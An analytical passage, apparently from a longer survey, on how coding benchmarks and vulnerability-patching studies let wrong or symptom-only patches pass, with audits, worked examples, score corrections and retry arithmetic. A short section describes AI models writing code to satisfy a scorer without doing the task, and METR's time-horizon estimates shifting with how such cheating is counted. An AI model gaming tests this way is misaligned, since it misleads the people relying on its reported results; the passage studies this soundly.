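While PatchDiff helps people find wrong patches, other researchers have tried to build stronger tests into the benchmark. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to find where a project needed more tests, narrowing the search from file to function to line, and then to write them. They ran the new tests on the gold patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been inadequate.

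One of UTBoost's examples comes from seaborn, a library for statistical charts. The task was to make its curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test removed the x and y values from the same rows. An IBM agent's patch dropped missing x values and missing y values separately, and it passed because the two lists were still the same length. UTBoost's test removed a single x value, so the lists differed in length and the patch raised an error. The gold patch drops the whole row if either value is missing.

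UTBoost found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and its new tests rejected 92 patches that had passed. It also found that SWE-bench sometimes misread test logs. For example, SWE-bench recorded a Django test whose log entry ran over two lines as "Regression for #9362", which is part of the test's description. Reading the logs correctly showed that 79 patches marked as passing had failed.

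Together the two corrections removed 169 passes from SWE-bench Verified. The paper's total of 345 also includes 176 from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version. Almost half of the corrections in Verified therefore had nothing to do with weak tests. Amazon's agent had led another agent, devlo, by 55% to 54.2%, and the corrections left them tied at 53.6%.

*SWE-ABS*, which has the same first author, goes much further, using GPT-5 in two stages. First, the model writes additional tests aimed at lines that affect the patched code or depend on it. Then it writes deliberately faulty versions of the gold patch that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version behaves differently from the gold patch. If a faulty version also passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test to catch it. If a version equivalent to the gold patch fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

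Yu and colleagues ran their new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. The leading agent, ByteDance's TRAE, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 points on a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 14.6 on Verified, so the harder tasks did not have stronger tests.

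It is less certain how many of the 2,184 patches are wrong. In the researchers' leading example, Django has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five other patches do not, so they fail if the password is a number, but they passed the original test because it used only the password "secret". The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords. These patches are wrong if Django is supposed to accept numeric passwords, and otherwise they only differ from the gold patch.

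The researchers knew of this danger. They inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 in which the new tests demanded some peculiarity of the gold patch, even after the automatic loosening. They corrected those tests before calculating the main results. Leaving out the 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2% of the passing patches. The researchers also read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Sorting the patches by type of error doesn't provide a separate estimate of how many were correct. As Wu and colleagues point out, the figure of 53 doesn't provide one either, because it counts tasks with bad tests, not good patches rejected.

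### Tests that reject a correct patch

Adding tests can only shrink the set of patches that pass. New tests may reject wrong patches, but they may also reject correct ones that solve the problem differently from the gold patch. The original SWE-bench tests already reject correct patches in many tasks.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or issue description of about 82 tasks (59.4%).

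The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepts only one implementation. One issue was a request for pylint to show Python's type annotations in the diagrams it draws. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the human programmer invented for the fix and that the issue never mentions. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly still fails if it gives the function any other name.

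In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue didn't request. For example, a SymPy pull request fixed three problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it passed roughly 50 of the faulty tasks, by guessing the unstated details, remembering them or some other means. Because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a model often failed, the audit provides little evidence about undeserved passes.

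OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, checks SWE-Bench Pro for both errors. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as potentially broken. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 separately and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An independent audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

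The two reviews disagreed most about tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The AI-assisted review listed this as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers' review in 9.4%. Both figures may well be too low, since neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had let through. A filter is also less likely to flag a test suite that accepts a subtly wrong patch than one that rejects every model's answer. The large drop that SWE-ABS produced on its SWE-Bench Pro sample also suggests that the figures are too low, if most of its rejections were justified.

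### What share of passes are false

Suppose that a model's attempt at a task is correct with probability *c*, and wrong but passing with probability *w*. If every correct patch passes, the model's score is *c* + *w*, and the share of its passes that are false is

*w* / (*c* + *w*).

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks correctly and passes 6 more with wrong patches. It scores 66%, and 9% of its passes (6 of 66) are false. A weaker model that solves 20 correctly and also passes 6 with wrong patches scores 26%, and 23% of its passes (6 of 26) are false. The tests inflate both scores by six points, but a pass by the weaker model is less likely to be correct.

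The same calculation makes the old repair programs and the new agents comparable. The last column is *w* divided by 1 − *c*, the share of all incorrect attempts that passed the tests.

| Attempts | Correct (*c*) | Wrong but passing (*w*) | False share of passes | Incorrect attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg, 105 bugs (Qi and colleagues) | 1.9% | 15.2% | 89% | 16% |
| Three agents, 500 tasks each (Wang and colleagues) | 52.0% | 6.4% | 11% | 13% |
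| Thirty agents, 500 tasks each (Yu and colleagues) | 59.0% | 14.6% | 20% | 36% |

In the first two rows, GenProg's tests and SWE-bench's accepted a similar share of incorrect attempts, but 89% of the passing patches were wrong for GenProg and 11% for SWE-bench. Most of that difference arises because GenProg produced correct patches less often. The comparison is rough, because GenProg tried many edits for each bug and could see the tests. The second row also counts Wang and colleagues' undecided patches as correct, and in the third, all patches that SWE-ABS rejected count as incorrect.

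Tests can also reject correct patches. If *r* is the probability that an attempt is correct but fails, the score becomes *c* − *r* + *w*, and the false share of passes becomes *w* / (*c* − *r* + *w*). Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks correctly, and the tests reject 5 of those patches and accept 5 wrong ones. The score is 60%, which matches the model's true success rate, but 5 of the 60 passing patches are wrong. This might not matter to someone comparing models, but it should concern anyone about to install one of those patches.

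If the tests still accepted 13% of incorrect attempts, a model that was right 90% of the time would have a false share of only about 1.5%. But a better model's mistakes may be subtler and harder for the same tests to catch. The higher figure in the table's last row fits that explanation, though SWE-ABS may instead have found more of the errors, or rejected more correct patches, than Wang and colleagues did. Running the SWE-ABS tests on the 877 older patches would help distinguish between these explanations.

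## Patches that remove the symptom and leave the cause

Many of the wrong patches that pass are symptom patches, like the subtraction in the `count_words` example. They pass most easily when the failure is a crash and the test checks only that the crash is gone. Most of the evidence comes from research on security bugs, because that research often tests patches this way. Someone who reports a *vulnerability*, a bug that an attacker could exploit, usually supplies a *proof of concept*, an input that triggers it. Many benchmarks run that one input on the patched program and count the patch as a success if the program doesn't crash.

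### Five forms of symptom patch

An invented stock-keeping program shows the common forms side by side:

```python
def units_sold(orders):
    return sum(o.quantity for o in orders)    # counts cancelled orders too

def units_left(stock, orders):
    left = stock - units_sold(orders)
    if left < 0:
        raise ValueError("more sold than in stock")
    return left
```

A shop has 10 lamps. One customer orders 5 and cancels, and another orders 8. The shop should have 2 lamps left, but the program arrives at −3 and stops with an error. A principled patch makes `units_sold` skip cancelled orders. Each of these edits also gets rid of the error:

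| Form | Edit | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Guard before the crash | Return 0 if `left` is negative | The same orders, because the shop has 2 lamps but lists none |
| Swallowed exception | Catch the error on the product page and show "sold out" | A shop that really has sold too many and now gets no warning |
| Disabled check | Delete the `if` statement | New code that uses the result and cannot handle −3 |
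| Fix at one call site | Remove cancelled orders on the product page before calling `units_left` | A warehouse report that calls `units_left` directly |
| Hard-coded value | Ignore any order for exactly 5 lamps | A cancelled order for 4, or a real order for 5 |

All five patches pass a test that only checks for the error. If the test checks that the answer is 2, the guard, the swallowed exception and the deleted check fail. The hard-coded value still passes, and so does the call-site fix if the test goes through the product page.

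SWE-bench's tests usually compare a result with the expected one, so a patch that merely prevents a crash will often fail. This may be why symptom patches look different outside security. Fixes that cover only some cases do pass, as Wang and colleagues and the SWE-ABS researchers found. A patch that disables a check can also pass, as CodeStory's did for sympy-22714.

### A guard in the wrong half of mruby

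*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that an AI agent added to mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. mruby's compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine then carries out. The compiler passes up to 14 arguments to a method separately, but packs 15 or more into a single array. The virtual machine counts the arguments to determine whether to look for an array.

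In one kind of assignment, the compiler has to pack the arguments into an array once there are 13 ordinary ones, because two further values bring the total to 15. A wrong constant made it start packing at 14. With exactly 13, the compiler left the arguments separate, and the virtual machine treated the first one as the array and read memory it should not have touched.

mruby's developers corrected the compiler. The agent instead added a check to the virtual machine, just before the crash, that the first argument really is an array. This stopped the reported crash, but two kinds of input expose the patch. Other routines in the virtual machine read arguments in the same way and don't have the new check, so a similar assignment to part of an array still reads the wrong memory. And if the first argument happens to be an array, the check succeeds and the program takes that one argument for the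 whole list. It then produces a wrong answer without any error, which users may not notice for a long time.

### Examples from a repair contest

DARPA, a US military research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which teams built systems to find and repair vulnerabilities automatically. *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, describes several more patches that remove only the symptom. When a program hung in an endless loop, agents commonly added a fixed limit on repetitions. The loop is still faulty, and a large but legitimate file may need more repetitions than the limit allows.

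Other patches dealt with dangling pointers, which are references to memory the program has already released. The agents changed the code that called a faulty memory function but didn't fix the function, so the bug returns when someone calls it from somewhere else.

*PatchIsland* (2026), which describes a repair system from the same contest, gives an example in which a Java program crashed while reading JSON. The patch caught the exception at the top level, so the program kept running, but the fault in the parsing code remained. Any other program that uses the parser without catching the exception can still crash.

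PatchIsland reports that 1 of 33 patches was plausible but wrong for vulnerabilities the contest intended, which came with functional tests (tests of normal behaviour). For unintended vulnerabilities, which had no such tests, 10 of 14 patches were plausible but wrong. The numbers are small and the two groups of bugs may differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the functional tests account for much of the difference.

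### Where agents put their patches

When a program crashes, the error report lists the functions that were running (the crash stack). An agent can therefore easily find where the program failed, but the mistake that led to the failure may be somewhere else.

Shen and colleagues tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, a set of 300 security tasks. The agent passed 97.3% of them, and 81% of its patches edited a function on the crash stack. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed the bug outside the crash stack, but 64% of the agent's patches for those tasks still edited a function on it. In these tasks, such an edit is a reason to suspect that the patch treats only the symptom, though it doesn't prove it, since a bug can have more than one good fix.

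The researchers then built a benchmark of 213 tasks whose proper fixes all lie outside the crash stack. The three best of 11 agents passed more than 97% of the tasks when their patches were tested only on the original crashing input. Testing on additional crashing inputs reduced this to between 75% and 82%. When the patched programs also had to behave correctly on harmless inputs and pass the project's tests, the three agents solved only about half of the tasks. Averaged over all 11 agents, the score from a single crashing input was 1.83 times the score with all the checks.

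That ratio doesn't apply to security bugs in general, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks where patching at the crash site is likely to be wrong. The strict score may also reject some sound patches, since it compares the program's behaviour with a single reference fix's. The additional crashing inputs don't have this problem, so the drop to between 75% and 82% is the more reliable measure of how many patches left the vulnerability open.

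### Tests that the maintainers wrote for the fix

Another way to look for symptom patches is to run the tests that developers added with their own fix. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, point out that such tests can reflect where the root cause lies and how best to fix it. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, used them to judge patches for 112 past bugs (62 in Go programs, 25 in C or C++ and 25 in Rust) from 84 open-source projects.

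Each patch goes through four stages. The patched program must build, and the proof of concept must not crash it in any of ten runs. It must then pass the project's existing tests, followed by the new tests from the developers' fix. The researchers included a bug only if the developers' fix added meaningful tests and passed all four stages.

The researchers illustrate the difference with PHP's `range()` function, which produces a sequence of values. PHP decided whether to treat the two inputs as strings by doing arithmetic on internal codes for their types. This method misjudged some mixed pairs, so `range(9.9, [])`, with a number and an empty array, crashed when PHP read the number as a string. The developers replaced the arithmetic with a direct check of the types.

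A more defensive patch could leave the arithmetic alone and raise an error just before the crash unless both inputs are strings. It would stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but it would also reject `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept by converting the string to a number. Only the developers' new test covers that call. Le and colleagues offer this patch as an illustration and don't attribute it to a model.

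They also ran three of Anthropic's Claude models on all 112 bugs:

| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Developers' new tests passed | Crash stopped but new tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 bugs |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 bugs |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 bugs |

Opus 4.7 wrote patches that stopped the crash for 101 bugs, but 33 of those patches failed the developers' new tests. The models scored about the same on the existing tests.

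In the paper's table, the share of crashes stopped rose by 12.5 percentage points between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, and the share of bugs whose patches passed the developers' tests rose by 16.9. Among patches that stopped the crash, the share that failed the new tests fell from 44% to 33%, which is still high. These figures don't support the abstract's conclusion that newer models are better at suppressing symptoms but improve "only marginally" on the developers' tests.

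A second experiment gives better evidence that models fit their patches to the reported case. For each of the 62 Go bugs, the researchers showed Sonnet 4.0 the short program that triggers the crash. The model then stopped the crash for 59 bugs, up from 43, but passed the developers' tests for only 30, up from 26.

A patch that fails the developers' tests may still have fixed the cause. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of these tests may be too narrow, like those that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Nobody checked which of the 33 failed patches only removed the symptom and which were sound alternative fixes. The researchers also ran each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance. For these reasons, they regard the pass rate on the developers' tests as a lower bound on the quality of the patches.

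### When a guard is the right fix

Le and colleagues argue that a fix that stops the proof of concept from working but breaks a small part of the feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and hides the vulnerability. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026), a news report on the study, applies the phrase more broadly, to patches that block the path to a crash but leave the flaw in place.

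The researchers didn't measure this harm, and whether it occurs depends on what people do after installing the patch. If the maintainers close the issue, they may stop looking for the cause, while an attacker who reads the patch learns where to look. If the maintainers treat the guard as temporary and keep the issue open, it blocks the known attack while they work on a proper fix. That can matter a great deal, because Shen and colleagues cite an average of 52 days for vendors to fix a vulnerability in 2021. While the issue stays open, even an incomplete guard is better than nothing, provided it doesn't block valid inputs.

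A guard can also be the permanent fix. The developers of OpenEXR, a library for reading and writing image files, fixed one bug by adding a boundary check that reports an error. Codex submitted almost the same check, though Shen and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized the developers' fix. An image file comes from outside the program and can contain any numbers. If those numbers are invalid, there is no earlier mistake in the program to correct, and rejecting the file is the right response.

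In mruby, by contrast, the program's own compiler had created the mismatch that the guard detected. A guard placed where bad data enters the program can remove the cause, but one deeper in the code often hides a mistake the program made earlier. The guard also has to reject only invalid data, and the defensive PHP patch rejects some valid data too.

Human programmers also write patches that leave the cause in place. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) examines vulnerabilities that needed more than one patch. In one case, the first patch added a check on a device's name, and a later patch corrected the check and closed a new vulnerability. The study also describes a complete fix that arrived 18 days late.

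### 1Password's six vulnerabilities

The security company 1Password published a bleaker result in August 2026. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* ("Fix-Like Artifacts ..."), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six recent vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, Google Chrome and the mail server Exim.

Each model made 540 attempts per vulnerability, 20 for every combination of nine prompts and three ways of working. The researchers removed 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the real fix, which left 6,080 patches. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives the breakdown:

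| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability fixed, nothing else changed | 26.0% |
| Vulnerability fixed, other behaviour changed | 20.1% |
| Vulnerability not fully fixed | 49.3% |
| Vulnerability fixed, new one introduced | 2.3% |
| Vulnerability not fixed, new one introduced | 2.2% |

1Password's own account, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), reports that more than a third of the patches in the top two rows were fragile. These patches blocked a route to the dangerous code but left that code in place. In Spring AI, a Java toolkit for building AI applications, text from a user could reach a component that runs expressions as code. Both models often neutralised selected characters in the text, which may stop the known attack but not one that uses other characters. A correct fix replaces the component with a restricted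 version.

The prompts varied in what they told the models about the cause and the fix. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, reports that models succeeded 65.0% of the time with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance. Models often followed wrong instructions even when the results of running the code contradicted them. A bug report that confidently names the wrong cause may therefore be worse for a model than one that describes only the failure.

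1Password's account, updated in October, gives 31% for correct guidance and 15% for wrong guidance. It probably defines success differently from the August account. Rates of 65% and 50% are hard to reconcile with an average of 26%, so the August figures seem to include fixes that changed other behaviour, while the 31% counts only clean fixes. The figure for wrong guidance is nearly the same in both accounts, so 1Password may have mixed the two definitions in its update. If so, the rate of clean fixes with wrong guidance was below 15%.

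### How far to trust the 26%

The study tested thousands of patches, but they covered only six vulnerabilities. The researchers chose these six because their official fixes were complicated and touched several files, functions or paths through the code. Success varied widely from one vulnerability to another, so a different six could have produced a very different average. The 26% also includes attempts in which the researchers deliberately gave the model wrong information.

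Another weakness is that the two models under test also graded the patches. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that cites the paper section by section, reports that the automatic grades agreed with the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux vulnerability, 248 of 783 patches contained an off-by-one error, and the graders caught 24 of them.

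The Linux maintainers had made the same error in their first fix, which the researchers had given the graders as the correct answer. The reported share of clean fixes for Linux is therefore probably too high. The maintainers' error also shows why the study needed a human comparison group. It has none, so nobody can tell whether 26% is poor for bugs this difficult.

1Password launched a new research unit with this study, so it had a commercial reason to want a striking result. The security firm Trail of Bits, which called the benchmark misleading, had an interest too. *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) notes that the firm was OpenAI's partner in a patching initiative that the study discusses. Trail of Bits was also the most recent former employer of all three of the study's authors.

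1Password has released all 6,480 patches, so outsiders can regrade them. After feedback, it said that the constraints it chose may have limited what the tools could produce. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* adds that the study didn't test newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 26% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models fix vulnerabilities in general. The effect of wrong guidance is more convincing, because grading errors alone are unlikely to explain a difference of 50 percentage points. The researchers' claim, quoted by TechRadar, that an unreviewed patch is "a net-negative by a considerable margin" goes beyond their data. They counted good and bad patches but didn't measure how much harm the bad ones do or how much the good ones prevent.

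### When the code fits the scorer

A model can also write code to satisfy the scorer without doing the task at all. Evaluators must then decide how to count those attempts, and that decision can affect the results more than any difference between models.

In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The estimates were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated. The estimate is lower when those attempts count as failures than when they count as successes.

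The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest, although both describe the same model. METR doesn't consider these figures robust, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When a model is near the limit of what a set of tasks can measure, a few disputed attempts on the longest tasks can shift the estimate greatly.

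## Runs that reach a passing patch by luck, by retrying or from memory

Two agents can submit the same fix for the same issue, one after tracing the bug to its cause and the other after thirty failed edits. A benchmark records the same success for both. The difference shows only in the *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of files an agent opened, edits it made and commands it ran. An untidy trajectory doesn't make the patch worse, but it may be a sign that the agent would fail on a similar task, or that the tests let through a patch the agent didn't understand.

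### How AgentLens grades a run

*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that grades trajectories and applies it to runs of the OpenHands agent with eight models on SWE-bench Verified. The program needs at least five passing runs of a task, so the analysis covers 47 tasks, with 1,136 passing and 679 failing runs in total.

AgentLens first uses fixed rules to label every step. *Exploration* means reading and searching, *implementation* means editing the source code, *verification* means running tests or rereading an edited file, and *orchestration* means planning and bookkeeping. The label depends on earlier steps, so opening a file can count as exploration before an edit and as verification after it. To check the rules, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps. At least two thirds of these labellers agreed on 192 steps, and the rules gave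 the same label for 93.8% of those.

The program then merges five passing runs of the same task into one graph of known ways to solve it. Runs that begin with equivalent steps share a path, which branches where they diverge. Two steps can count as equivalent if they read overlapping lines of the same file or run similar search commands. The graph never includes the run that AgentLens is grading.

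Finally, AgentLens compares the run with the graph and gives it a score from 0 to 100:

| Part of the score | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Coverage of the steps on the best-matching path | 25 |
| Coherence (steady progress, few reversals or repeats) | 25 |
| Presence of each kind of step found in the reference | 18 |
| Similar order of exploration, implementation and so on | 12 |
| Right steps in the right order | 10 |
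| Tests passed | 10 |

Coherence depends on how often the agent moves forward, for example from reading to editing, and how often it backtracks, for example from testing to reading. It also depends on *blind retries*, in which the agent repeats nearly the same action. With *F* forward moves, *B* backtracks and *R* blind retries among *T* transitions, coherence is

*F* / (*F* + *B*) × (1 − *R* / *T*).

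A run with 12 transitions, of which 6 are forward moves, 2 are backtracks and 4 are blind retries, has a coherence of 6/8 × 8/12 = 0.5, so it earns half of the 25 points.

Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run Ideal if it scores at least 70, Solid if it scores from 47 up to 70, and a *Lucky Pass* if it scores below 47. Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) were Solid and 122 (10.7%) were Lucky Passes. The share varied greatly between models:

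| Model | Runs that passed | Lucky share of passes | Rank by pass rate | Rank by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 0.5% | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 1.0% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 18.7% | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 19.4% | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 23.2% | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 15.3% | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7.6% | 7 | 4 |
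| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 4.1% | 8 | 3 |

All eight models change rank when they are ordered by score instead of success rate, though the top two only swap places. GPT-4o succeeds least often but rises from last to third because its runs are comparatively tidy. The ranking by score uses only passing runs, but GPT-4o stays third when failing runs count too, or comes fourth if the score includes the ten points for passing the tests. Its rise doesn't seem to come from solving easier tasks, since the order stayed the same on the 22 tasks that every model solved at least once.

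### Five kinds of Lucky Pass

The program also sorts the Lucky Passes into five categories:

| Category | Runs | Typical run |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 42 (34.4%) | Retries and loops, with 19.6 of 35.6 steps wasted on average |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 (33.6%) | Few of the steps found in other passing runs |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 (15.6%) | A fix within eight steps and no testing |
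| Divergent but valid | 15 (12.3%) | A coherent approach that the graph doesn't contain |
| Excessive exploration | 5 (4.1%) | A long, unfocused search |

These names suggest causes that the program cannot detect. Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 minimal and unverified runs. Sahoo and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Memory is another possible explanation, because a model that saw the human fix in training needs few steps to reproduce it.

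The paper's abstract describes Lucky Passes as runs with regression cycles (the agent goes back over earlier work), blind retries, missing verification or steps in a disorderly sequence. Regression cycles are in fact more common in Ideal runs, appearing in 47.6% of them and 18.0% of Lucky Passes. Blind retries are also slightly more common in Ideal runs (44.5% against 39.3%), but they waste an average of 2.7 steps in Ideal runs and 11.4 in Lucky Passes. The program marked 94.3% of Lucky Passes as missing verification, although 65 of the 122 included some verification. A low score therefore often means that a run had little in common with other passing runs, rather than that the agent kept trying things until something worked.

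GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in Sphinx, a documentation tool, then fixed it and tested the fix. AgentLens still scored the run at 37 because it covered only 11.3% of the reference steps. Sahoo and colleagues accept such runs as valid alternatives. Without the 15 runs in that category, the Lucky share falls from 10.7% to 9.4%.

The researchers also chose the cut-off of 47, rounding up from 46.4, the threshold that best separated passing runs from failing ones in a pilot with 278 runs. But the pilot used a different score, with other weights and no points for passing the tests. The score they applied the cut-off to gives every passing run ten points for passing. The Lucky share also depends on the choice of reference runs. It came to 8.3% when the researchers rebuilt the graphs from other passing runs, which excluded those by the model under assessment.

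### Whether untidy runs produce worse patches

Sahoo and colleagues write that Lucky Passes end in correct patches, but the only evidence for this is that the tests passed. They also describe the 41 incomplete implementations as partial fixes that passed because the tests were weak, which contradicts the claim that the patches are correct. The program assigned the category from the trajectory, and the researchers report no further tests or manual review that would show which description is right.

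One of their cases shows that a wasteful run can still produce a good edit. GPT-4.1 had to make Django save a record to the right database, which required adding one argument to one line. It made the edit within the first few steps and ran the relevant tests successfully at step 43. It then spent another 57 steps rereading the same directories, and used 2.6 million tokens in total. Nothing in the account suggests that the fix was wrong.

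A more serious doubt is whether some Lucky Passes were passes at all. The task requests-1724 accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes and seems to be the bug with Unicode method names that SWE-Llama 13b fixed in 2023. According to the appendix, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug and stopped without editing the source code. GPT-4.1 spent 34 steps reading and searching and also made no edits. Both runs count as passes, and the paper doesn't explain why.

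The agents may have made a file change that is missing from the log or the labels, or the tests may be able to pass without a fix. As noted earlier, most of this task's fail-to-pass tests may have failed before the fix only because of a fault in a web service. The original crash happens only on Python 2, so a test for it would pass on Python 3 with or without the fix. If the tests can pass without a fix, a pass on this task isn't evidence about any of the agents, including GPT-4o, whose careful run, with a new regression test, scored 88. Running the benchmark's tests several times on the unedited code would show whether they can.

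Indirect evidence suggests that Lucky Passes include more wrong patches than Ideal runs, but nobody has measured this. On a related score that gives no points for the outcome, a randomly chosen passing run ranks above a randomly chosen failing run about 77% of the time. Untidy runs therefore fail more often, so they probably produce more wrong patches, and weak tests will let some of those through. Running the stricter SWE-ABS tests on the patches from all 1,136 passing runs would show whether they reject Lucky Passes more often than Ideal runs.

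### Why retries raise the share of false passes

If an agent can start over until the tests pass, it will pass more tasks, but a growing share of those passes will be false. Retrying doesn't change the chance of a false pass on any one task. If each attempt has probability *c* of being correct and *w* of being wrong but passing, the first pass is false with probability *w* / (*c* + *w*), whether it comes on the first attempt or the twentieth. The overall share rises because tasks differ in difficulty. Easy tasks pass early, so later passes come mainly from hard tasks, where the agent may be more likely to write a wrong patch that passes than a correct one.

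Suppose that half the tasks are easy, with *c* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.03, and half are hard, with *c* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.03. About 5% of the passes on easy tasks are false, compared with 75% on hard ones. If attempts at the same task are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is

1 − (1 − *c* − *w*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Stopping at the first pass then gives these results:

| Attempts allowed | Tasks passed | Correct | Wrong but passing | False share of passes |
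|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.5% | 30.5% | 3.0% | 9% |
| 5 | 58.9% | 49.6% | 9.3% | 16% |
| 10 | 66.8% | 51.8% | 14.9% | 22% |
| 20 | 77.9% | 54.6% | 23.3% | 30% |
| No limit | 100% | 60.1% | 39.9% | 40% |

Raising the limit from five attempts to twenty adds 19 points to the score, but 14 of those points are wrong patches.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports the same effect in HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises. Models wrote at least 200 solutions to each HumanEval exercise and at least 50 to each MBPP exercise. A solution counted as a false pass if it passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. On HumanEval, the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and more gradually for the Code Llama models. The researchers couldn't explain why the models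 differed.

They also built a mathematical model with easy and hard tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of the tasks were easy, with an 87% chance of a correct solution on each attempt, and 42% were hard, with a 13% chance. The original tests accepted a quarter of the wrong solutions. With these values, one failed attempt raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to 83%. After two failures, the third attempt has a 15% chance of being correct and a 21% chance of being wrong but still passing the tests.

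The best number of attempts therefore depends on how much harm a false pass does. In the HumanEval experiment, if a false pass did four times as much harm as a correct solution did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, even if computing cost nothing. In the mathematical model, almost every language model did best with no attempts when the harm was ten times as great.

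Retries also can't always make up for a weak model. GPT-4o's single attempts were correct more often than some weaker models' passing solutions, so those models couldn't catch up however often they retried. False passes were less readable than correct solutions and more often violated instructions about naming and comments.

These experiments used older models, short functions and human-written tests. There is less evidence from whole software projects. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced the agent of that name, reports that the agent, using GPT-4, passed 17.9% of SWE-bench Lite on one attempt and 32.7% when any of six attempts could count. Its table doesn't show how many of the additional passes were correct patches and how many were false passes.

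Wu and colleagues' revision experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, described earlier, comes closer to answering that. About 64% of the additional passes on the model-written tests were false, compared with 22% of the passes before the revision. Revising a patch differs from starting again, but in both cases the model keeps trying until a limited set of tests passes.

### Passing on every run

Someone who asks an agent to fix a bug once will care more about how often a single attempt works than about whether at least one of six does. *Pass@k* measures whether at least one of *k* runs passes, and *pass^k* measures whether all of them do, both averaged over tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) credits pass^k to τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools and talk to users. If *s* out of *n* runs of a task passed, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose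 *k* of the *s* passing runs, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* runs. With four passes in five runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 6/10.

Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly on pass@5 and pass^5. Suppose one agent always passes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the rest, while another has a 60% chance of passing each task. Both average 60%. The consistent agent also scores 60% on pass@5 and pass^5, but the erratic one scores 99% on pass@5 and only 8% on pass^5.

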